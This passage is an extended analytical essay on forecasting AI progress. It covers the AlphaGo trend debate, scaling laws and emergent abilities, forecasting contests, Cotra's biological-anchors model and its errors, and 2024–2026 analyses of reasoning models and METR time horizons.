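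Depth also mattered. The network had eight layers of weights, and removing any one of the five that scanned the image for local patterns made the results worse, though none of these held more than 1% of the weights. Two newer techniques helped as well. A simpler formula for each unit's output, max(0, x), made training several times faster, and switching off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step stopped the network from merely memorising its examples. The old objection to deep networks had been accurate for the data and computers of the 1980s, but both had changed by 2012.

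Few people in computer vision expected this, although there had been some evidence for it. Neural networks were already close to human accuracy at reading handwritten digits. Vision researchers regarded the digit dataset as a toy, which was reasonable, since early success on easy problems had misled AI researchers before. Even after the contest, some vision researchers wondered whether the method would work for anything except labelling whole photographs. Within a year or two, it was also the best way to locate objects within them.

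### Go before and after AlphaGo

People expected Go to be the game that computers could not play. A typical position offers around 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly four billion lines of play, compared with 810,000 in chess. Players also have no simple way, such as counting captured pieces, to judge who is winning. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in *Wired* that beating a top professional on equal terms might take another ten years, though he said he did not like making predictions.

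AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. It still searched through possible moves, but it used one neural network to pick out moves worth considering and another to estimate who was ahead.

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a long argument about AI progress, used AlphaGo as a test case and debated whether anyone could have predicted it from the trend. Christiano expects AI's abilities and effects to grow fairly continuously, while Yudkowsky expects abrupt leaps. They discussed Go in September 2021, first in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) and then in another with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, published as Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

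Christiano measured progress in stones, the head start that a weaker player receives. He said that programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that the best reached the level of a strong amateur (4 or 5 dan) in 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, with one stone due to extra computing power, and was within one or two stones of the best humans. If these figures are right, the best humans were five to seven stones stronger than the 2012 programs, and extending the old trend would have given a computer victory around 2017 to 2019. That is at least a year later than it happened, but much closer than Coulom's guess.

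Someone who extended the trend in 2014 would have been nearly right about when computers would beat the champion, but would have badly underestimated how good they would be a year or two later. By 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. (The two men call it AlphaZero, the name of its successor.) Christiano put the old rate at about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware, and a bit more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. His first estimate in the conversation was five or six years ahead, and his last was about ten.

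### Was it a jump?

Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI. So a long series of small technical improvements does not guarantee a smooth rise in what the technology can do. If that is true of Go, it could be true of much more important abilities.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the size of the break and attributed it mainly to increased investment. Very few people had ever worked on computer Go, and progress came quickly when a large team at DeepMind replaced what had often been a single programmer. Christiano would have plotted playing strength against both time and research spending, and he guessed that most reasonable curves would have been roughly right. In his view, abilities that nobody has invested in are easy to improve suddenly, but the most valuable kinds of AI should improve more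 steadily because they will attract enormous investment long before they are finished.

Yudkowsky said Elo was the obvious measure and suspected that someone had tried different scales in hindsight until one made the result look predictable. He considered the rise from amateur 5 dan to the top professional level in four years an enormous leap. Christiano answered that his "stone" was just a fixed number of Elo points and that his chart dated from 2014. This answers the objection about the scale but gives less support to his claim about spending, because he had no curve of Go strength against money from before or after AlphaGo. He admitted in Yudkowsky and Christiano that he did not know in much detail what had happened in board games.

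The spending explanation is plausible, and it fits the historical records in which jumps were most common for features that people had made little effort to improve. But it doesn't much help a forecaster who has only the performance trend, since someone in 2014 would have needed to know that DeepMind was about to put a large team on Go. It also fits some cases less well, such as AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which Yudkowsky cited. The program astonished specialists in 2020 even though its predecessor had already surprised them. Many laboratories had worked on protein shapes for decades, so the problem was hardly neglected, although none had DeepMind's resources.

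Yudkowsky's broader objection was that Christiano was comparing AI with the wrong things. He argued that some industries produce smooth graphs because thousands of small improvements average out, so people who look for smooth graphs can always find them, but that the first aeroplane and the first atomic bomb were single inventions that either worked or did not. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to get much better after the first one before they mattered, and that they became an industry as they improved. He also complained, with some justification, that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo in support of his view without naming a forecast for the next few years that the two could bet on.

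The evidence supports a real break from trend in Go of about ten years, much larger than the one in image recognition. It does not establish how often heavily funded parts of AI will break from their trends.

### How long a negative result stays valid

The theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969) are still true, but the guess that multilayer networks would be sterile held up only until the 1980s. The 1988 warning that backpropagation would struggle with large problems fairly described the next two decades, after which more data and cheaper computing made it mostly obsolete. Many people had combined these claims into a general belief that neural networks did not work, so they had no reason to notice when some of the claims stopped being true.

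The critics of neural networks committed the first-step fallacy in reverse by assuming that an early failure would continue. Expecting little of networks was sensible for the fifteen years after 1970, and a forecaster who cared only about their commercial effects could have ignored them for longer. By the start of 2012, the same low expectations were wrong about what networks could do, because the hardware and data had changed and few people had gone back to check.

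Nobody can keep checking every abandoned idea, and most deserve to stay abandoned. It is easier to choose which to revisit if someone can identify what is missing. In 1970, neural networks lacked a way to train hidden layers, and nobody could have predicted when one would be found. By 1990 they mainly lacked data and computation, though few people realised how much of either they would need. Computation, at least, was improving at a rate that could be projected. At the average post-war rate, a dollar would buy about 8,000 times as much of it twenty years later, which was reason enough to plan on trying deep networks again.

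## Large language models, 2020–2024

For decades people could project how much computation a dollar would buy, but nobody could predict how much that computation would improve a neural network. Around 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that language models improve with scale along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. This gave forecasters a better basis for predicting AI progress than they had ever had, but most of the prominent forecasts from 2020 to 2022 still predicted too little progress or expected it too late.

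### How scaling laws work

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that the loss, L, fell as a power of the computation used in training, C:

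L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so every tenfold increase takes off 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation.

The law holds only for models that share a basic design, in this case the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The kind of training text must also be the same across models, as must the kind of test text. Developers must also divide the computation sensibly between making the model bigger and training it on more text.

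Kaplan's group got that last part wrong. They advised spending most of any extra computation on size, and developers did. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable weights in 2020, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion in 2021. Then in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow together. With N weights and D tokens of training text, their formula was

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

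The 1.69 is the loss that remains at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the weights but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same computation, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94. A 2021 forecast that extrapolated the number of weights would have been wrong within a year, although the loss was still falling smoothly. The two formulas also give different long-run predictions, since Kaplan's loss approaches zero while Hoffmann's levels off.

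### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Chinchilla's loss was less than 3% lower than Gopher's, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions from high-school to professional level, was 67.5%, compared with Gopher's 60%. Hoffmann's formula does not give the change in MMLU score. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums, for example, make up very little of that text. A model could therefore go from failing all such sums to getting them all right with little change in its loss.

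GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic improved sharply with size. The full version got two-digit additions right every time and three-digit additions about 80% of the time. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions right about half the time and three-digit additions less than 10% of the time. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases and called them emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. If they were right, forecasters can't use extrapolation to predict which new abilities larger models will have, which is what people most want to know.

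Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose a task takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, solves the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Ten-step tasks solved | Hundred-step tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
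| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 65% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The first four rows are equally spaced, but almost all the gain in the ten-step score comes between 80% and 95%. At 50% per step, a model would most likely fail every question on a 100-question test, and a researcher would conclude that it lacked the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 and related models with partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the sudden rises in performance became smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

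The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole task done, because a program with one wrong line in twenty may not run. But the reply gives forecasters a better quantity to extrapolate, accuracy per step, from which they can calculate the success rate. The result is sensitive to small errors in that quantity. On a ten-step task, a forecaster who expects 92% accuracy per step when the truth is 95% will predict 43% success instead of 60%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors are not, and a model that checks its work can recover from some of them. Scoring also does not seem to explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models stay near chance, even under partial-credit measures, until their pretraining loss falls below a certain level.

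### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems that are not multiple choice. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%.

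| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |

Both language results were far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected MATH to pass 50% as early as 2025, since most people would score below that. Google's Minerva passed it three years before they expected, on the day the 2022 question closed, and the forecast would have looked much better if Google had waited another day.

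The contest website limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have hurt their forecasts. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to a forecasting group with a strong record. That group faced no such limit, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026.

Google reported that its largest general model, PaLM, scored only 8.8% on MATH despite having 540 billion weights. Scale alone would therefore have left the score below the forecast. Training PaLM further on mathematical papers and web pages raised the score to 33.6%. Having the resulting model attempt each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. Forecasters could hardly have predicted these gains by extrapolating a trend in August 2021, because MATH was then five months old and few people had tried anything on it.

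Some forecasts were more accurate in the next round. Steinhardt published his own for June 2023, listing possible improvements and guessing how much each would add. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, although the contest's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. By 2025, the median forecasts that Epoch AI scored were mostly close, except for one on computer security that was 20 points too low.

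### Biological anchors, step by step

The most influential long-range forecast of the period came from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated a 10% chance that somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Copies of such a model would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

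Cotra's calculation starts with the computation required, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. As the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Biological Anchors*, a brain has about 10^15 connections, each firing roughly once a second, and one firing is worth about one operation, which gives 10^15 FLOP a second. Cotra multiplied this by ten to allow for human designs being less efficient than natural ones. A network running at 10^16 FLOP a second might have 10^15 weights, and from earlier projects she estimated that training it would take about H × 10^30 FLOP. H is the "horizon" in seconds, or roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. The horizon may be a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for running a company.

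Nobody knew the right H, so Cotra used three ranges and added three other comparisons with biology. The medians below come from the summary by Epoch AI and the weights from Alexander. (Epoch AI has the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round.)

| Anchor | Training computation, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
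| Network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. Some of the anchors are strange (the last one treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm), but this matters less than it might seem, because the weighted average of the exponents is 34.5, almost the same as for the medium-horizon network alone.

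In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and Cotra assumed that cheaper hardware would double this every two and a half years. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also accounted for algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result from less computation. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that matching the Toronto network's 2012 performance on ImageNet took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed that each halving would take two to three years instead, because researchers can practise on a standard image test but not on a transformative model that does not exist.

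Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, these rates multiply to 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32, or about 2.5. Effective computation, which is physical computation adjusted for better algorithms, would therefore grow about 2.5-fold a year. If the target lies a factors of ten away and growth is g-fold a year, the wait in years is

T = a / log₁₀(g)

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34, which is 11 orders of magnitude more. At 0.40 orders of magnitude per year, closing that gap would take about 28 years from 2020. Cotra's full calculation uses whole distributions and a spending cap, and its median is a few years later.

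In 2022, it made Alexander nervous that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though the estimates of required computation differed by many orders of magnitude. The formula also explains this pattern. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only seven and a half years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty. That is too harsh if the growth rate is known, because the range of dates is much narrower than the range of computation. But an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the entire wait.

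### Would a new paradigm void the estimate?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow because nobody knew how to build it with any amount of computation.

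Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on the hardware available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware is needed at each level of knowledge, and that only the first of these has a graph. Researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation, so with thirty years to search they would probably reach the goal by "some route that you don't know how to take". Cotra estimated the computation needed for one particular route, but a new paradigm would use computation in an entirely different way.

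Yudkowsky raised a strong objection to using a steady percentage rate of algorithmic progress to account for a change of paradigm as well as for methods that need less computation. If methods get twice as efficient every two or three years, then the techniques of 2006 with about fifty times the computation should have matched the AI of 2021. They could not have, because in 2006 there was no good way to use that much more computation. A leading entry for a film-recommendation prize in 2007 averaged 107 separate models because a single larger one would not have helped much.

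Cotra's defenders had a better reply when they read her date as a soft upper bound. Once somebody can afford the brute-force approach, somebody will presumably have taken either that approach or a cheaper one, so a new paradigm could only bring the date forward. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought her figures for the later decades were too low for this reason. Yudkowsky granted that the argument had some merit. He could not comfortably hold both that the estimate was uninformative and that it was predictably too late, and he eventually presented these as separate opinions. But the bound holds only if the brute-force approach works, which he also doubted. He guessed that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what people would expect of a GPT-4.

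### Which parameter was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast, relying on John Crox's 2025 comparison of it with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Her serious error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it turned out to be about 200%. In total, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year.

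Alexander says Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth. This may be a slip, because he gives the same figure for the actual growth in physical computation, and her rates for the years after 2025 come to only 2.5. Here is what the different rates imply for the same eleven factors of ten, starting in 2020.

| Assumption | Growth in effective computation a year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 2048 |
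| Expected growth as Alexander gives it | 3.6-fold | 2040 |
| The same, with Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 4.7-fold | 2036 |
| The same, with the actual rate for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 2032 |
| Actual growth throughout | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

Correcting that one parameter accounts for most of the change in the forecast. Crox got a similar answer, 2030, when he put the new figures into Tom Davidson's more elaborate successor to Cotra's model.

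Part of the error came from Cotra's decision to slow down the published trend, but the trend itself was also too slow. Hernandez and Brown had measured how quickly the compute needed to repeat a 2012 achievement fell. Later research found that algorithmic progress appears about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 that achievement was easy. Cotra needed the rate at the frontier, where much more was left to improve.

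Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that her estimate rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, correctly guessed that progress would be faster, and complained that she had entered the key growth rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges. He was right about the effect of this choice, since her published distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many people in the field now consider most likely.

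It is too early to say whether the corrected forecast is right. Alexander is pleased that it matches current expectations, but those expectations are only opinions, and nobody has trained a model that shows whether 3 × 10^34 FLOP is the right target. If the target is off by a factor of a thousand, the corrected date moves by about three years.

Alexander also concludes that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had occurred by early 2026. He regards reasoning models as a kink in one trend, too small to show up on Cotra's scale. His critics disagree, pointing out that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times GPT-4's training computation, whereas earlier GPT models had each taken roughly a hundred times their predecessor's, so developers must have found another way to improve. Yudkowsky's broader claim, that the date would come before 2050 through either deep learning or something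 that replaced it, looks right so far, though he declined to give a more specific date. His guess about levelling off has held up less well, since even models without reasoning training kept improving after GPT-4.

### The plateau predictions of 2022

Others thought language models were close to their limits. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws were only observations, which could stop holding at any time, as Moore's law had. More importantly, they described how well models predicted words, which he did not think amounted to understanding. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with the symbolic methods that most of them had given up.

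As a forecast of capability, Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was wrong almost at once. Within four months, Minerva had raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from 6.9% to 50.3%. A year after the essay, GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on a wide range of professional and academic exams. Alexander found in February 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held.

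Marcus's forecasts were more accurate when they were specific. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish mistakes and state invented facts fluently, and OpenAI acknowledged both problems when it released the model. He cared about reliability, while his opponents cared about average scores. As the table of ten-step tasks shows, a model can improve rapidly at individual steps and still fail most long tasks. Persistent errors therefore did not show that progress was ending, though he seems to have read them that way.

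In January 2022 Yann LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a bolder claim. He said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. By the end of the year, language models were correctly answering questions about what happens to the object. LeCun had named an obstacle, as a sceptic should, but it was not a real one, because text contained more about everyday physics than he supposed.

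The most careful warning came from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who estimated in 2022 that developers would run out of high-quality training text, probably before 2026. They based the estimate on measurements of how much text existed and how fast developers were using it. By 2024 they had moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages proved more useful than they had assumed. Their approach was still better than Marcus's because anyone could see which number would have to change for the conclusion to fail.

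### Extrapolating the wrong quantity

Extrapolation could still work in these years, despite the failures. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It did nearly as well on a set of programming problems, after choosing a measure that changes smoothly, the average logarithm of the success rate. The continuity view thus worked very well within one paradigm when applied to the right quantity.

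Extrapolation did not work for every task, even in that same exercise. On a test of judging whether a bet was wise given the odds, larger models had done steadily worse because they were swayed by how the bet turned out. There were enough earlier results to extrapolate a trend, which predicted further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

Moravec, Cotra and the people who counted weights all extended real trends that were too loosely connected to what they wanted to predict. Moravec is the clearest case, since he was right about the hardware to within two years. Cotra came much closer by adding a term for better methods, but went wrong because she measured it on an old task. She also wanted to predict an effect on the world, but her calculation gave only the date when a training run would become affordable. The MATH forecasters are the exception. Their test was only five months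 old and there was no good quantity to extrapolate, so they would have done better with a wider range of possible scores than with a different trend line.

Effective computation is the best candidate so far for a quantity that carries over from one method to the next. But researchers estimate the algorithmic part of it afterwards, from how well new models perform for the computation they use. They can therefore count almost any new technique as algorithmic progress, which would make the trend appear to continue whatever happens. A forecaster who wants to use effective computation to test the continuity view has to commit to a rate of algorithmic progress in advance. Cotra did this, which made it possible to find out that she was wrong.

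## Reasoning models, 2024–2026

In late 2024, many people were debating whether language models had stopped improving with scale. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, while Dean and Lifland (2025) were surveying people for *AI 2025 Forecasts* about the coming year's benchmark scores. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Anyone forecasting 2025 and 2026 had to decide whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

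### What changed in 2024

Pretraining uses text that people have already written. Reasoning training starts instead from problems with checkable answers, such as an equation with a known solution or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests. The model writes out several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. In one widely used method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, the strength of the push on each attempt depends on

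reward − average reward of the group

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. Training reinforces habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach when they lead to right answers, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

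The second change was to use more computation on each answer, mostly by letting the model write thousands of words of reasoning before it replies. This helps most on long tasks. If a model with 95% accuracy per step learns to correct four out of five of its mistakes, its accuracy rises to 99%. Its success rate on ten-step tasks then rises from 60% to 90%, by the earlier arithmetic.

In late 2024, someone judging the new method on its own terms could have predicted that it would help most where a program can check the answer. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, enthusiasts expected the gains in mathematics and coding to spread to messier work, because the gains from training models to follow instructions had spread surprisingly well. During 2025, reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but these gains did not carry over to messier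 work in the same way.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI tested whether progress had really sped up by asking which curves best predicted results they had not been fitted to. The April 2026 test used four measures of capability:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The logarithm of the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.
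- An index built from several mathematics benchmarks.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

The mathematics index had to put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers together.

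Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant rate of progress |
| Two straight lines | Separate a and b for reasoning models and for the rest | A possible jump and a possible change of slope |
| Line with at most one bend | The computer picks the date of the bend, if any | A possible change of slope |
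| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, even if it is useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to early data and scored its predictions of later data. For the capabilities index, the first fit used data up to June 2024. The analysts then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. They had decided beforehand to use the typical error over the next six months as the main score. To check that the best-scoring curve did not depend on a few AI models, they repeated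 the test with different rules for which releases to count, and with some of the data left out.

On the first three measures, the two straight lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best.

This is good evidence that the trend broke, but not of the current shape of progress. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well as the two lines, and they have very different implications for 2028. No one could have used the two lines from the start, because in June 2024 there were no reasoning models to draw the second line through. The analysts chose their candidate curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had arrived.

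*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the approach behind the capabilities index, reached a similar result with a different method that did not sort the models into kinds. It looked for a single change in slope and found one in April 2024. The slope afterward was 1.95 times the slope before, just short of the doubling that the paper used as its threshold for an acceleration. OpenAI released o1-preview five months later, so either the date is a little off or reasoning training was not the whole cause.

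WeirdML may differ from the other three measures because developers hadn't trained their models to work under such tight constraints, or because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, which fits the disappointment about messier work in 2025. These data therefore don't establish that AI progress as a whole doubled in speed.

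### How fast the time horizon grew

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model a set of software tasks and compares its results with how long skilled people take. It then fits

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. That does not make every task of that length a coin toss. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

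METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with a set of 228 and estimated how quickly the horizon of the best models had been doubling.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year, and one every 89 days multiplies it by 17. Since the 196-day figure includes the recent fast years, growth before 2024 was presumably slower still. (The new column's first entry relies on old estimates for the earliest models, which METR did not test again.)

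The break appears in both sets of tasks, but its size depends a lot on the set. Over the same two years, the horizon grew about tenfold a year on METR's old tasks and seventeenfold on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. The times for the longest tasks are also the least certain, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

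Another problem is that doubling a task's length may not always add the same amount of difficulty. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models without this assumption. They replaced log₂(t), where t is human time, with a flexible curve f(log₂(t)), the same for every AI model, and fitted its shape to the data. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. When they held out whole families of tasks and predicted the results, their version beat METR's on all twelve of the scores they calculated.

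On the new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. On a logarithmic scale, most of that rise fell within the flat stretch, where longer tasks are about as hard for AI as shorter ones. This could suggest that the acceleration of 2024 was partly an illusion caused by measuring in minutes.

But Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into minutes, and the rescaled estimates lay almost exactly on METR's published points. METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth and did not calculate new doubling times. Because the points barely move, the steepening after 2024 should remain when the chart is read as a measure of ability. However, the claim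 that a model with a 15-minute horizon is far better than one with a 4-minute horizon no longer holds.

### Two S-curves in place of one exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed a very different reading of METR's data. They treat the base model and reasoning as separate technologies, each with its own S-curve, and multiply them because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. For a model released on date d, the time horizon is

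h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where b is the S-curve for base models, r is the one for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their importance. For models without reasoning training, r is zero.

By one estimate, the base curve reached its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, in November 2024. Reasoning then became the main source of growth, and its own inflection point would come in June 2026. Progress would level off soon afterwards unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived. This forecast makes the discontinuity view testable. Computing hardware followed a similar pattern, in which a series of flattening curves added up to steady growth for as long as new ones kept arriving.

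Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of several S-curves whose inflection points come at regular intervals. At first all the components grow exponentially, and the product grows at its fastest rate. Each time a component flattens, the product's percentage growth rate falls a step, until the last one flattens and the product levels off. The theorem shows how separate technologies can look like one exponential, but it doesn't explain why growth sped up after 2024, because its growth rate only falls. Growth can speed up in the fitted version because r switches on abruptly with the first reasoning models.

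METR's exponential and the two S-curves give similar values until about July 2026. This is largely to be expected, because the early part of any S-curve is almost exactly exponential. The table compares a single S-curve with the exponential that matches its early growth, assuming an initial continuous growth rate of 10% a month, which is a doubling time of just under seven months.

| Months from the inflection point | S-curve, % of its ceiling | Exponential, % of the same ceiling |
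|---|---|---|
| −30 | 5 | 5 |
| −10 | 27 | 37 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| +10 | 73 | 272 |
| +20 | 88 | 739 |

The exponential is only 37% higher than the S-curve ten months before the inflection point, but more than eight times as high twenty months after it. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of four, so no analysis of such data could reliably tell the two curves apart at the earlier point. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. With data from only the left-hand side of the curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

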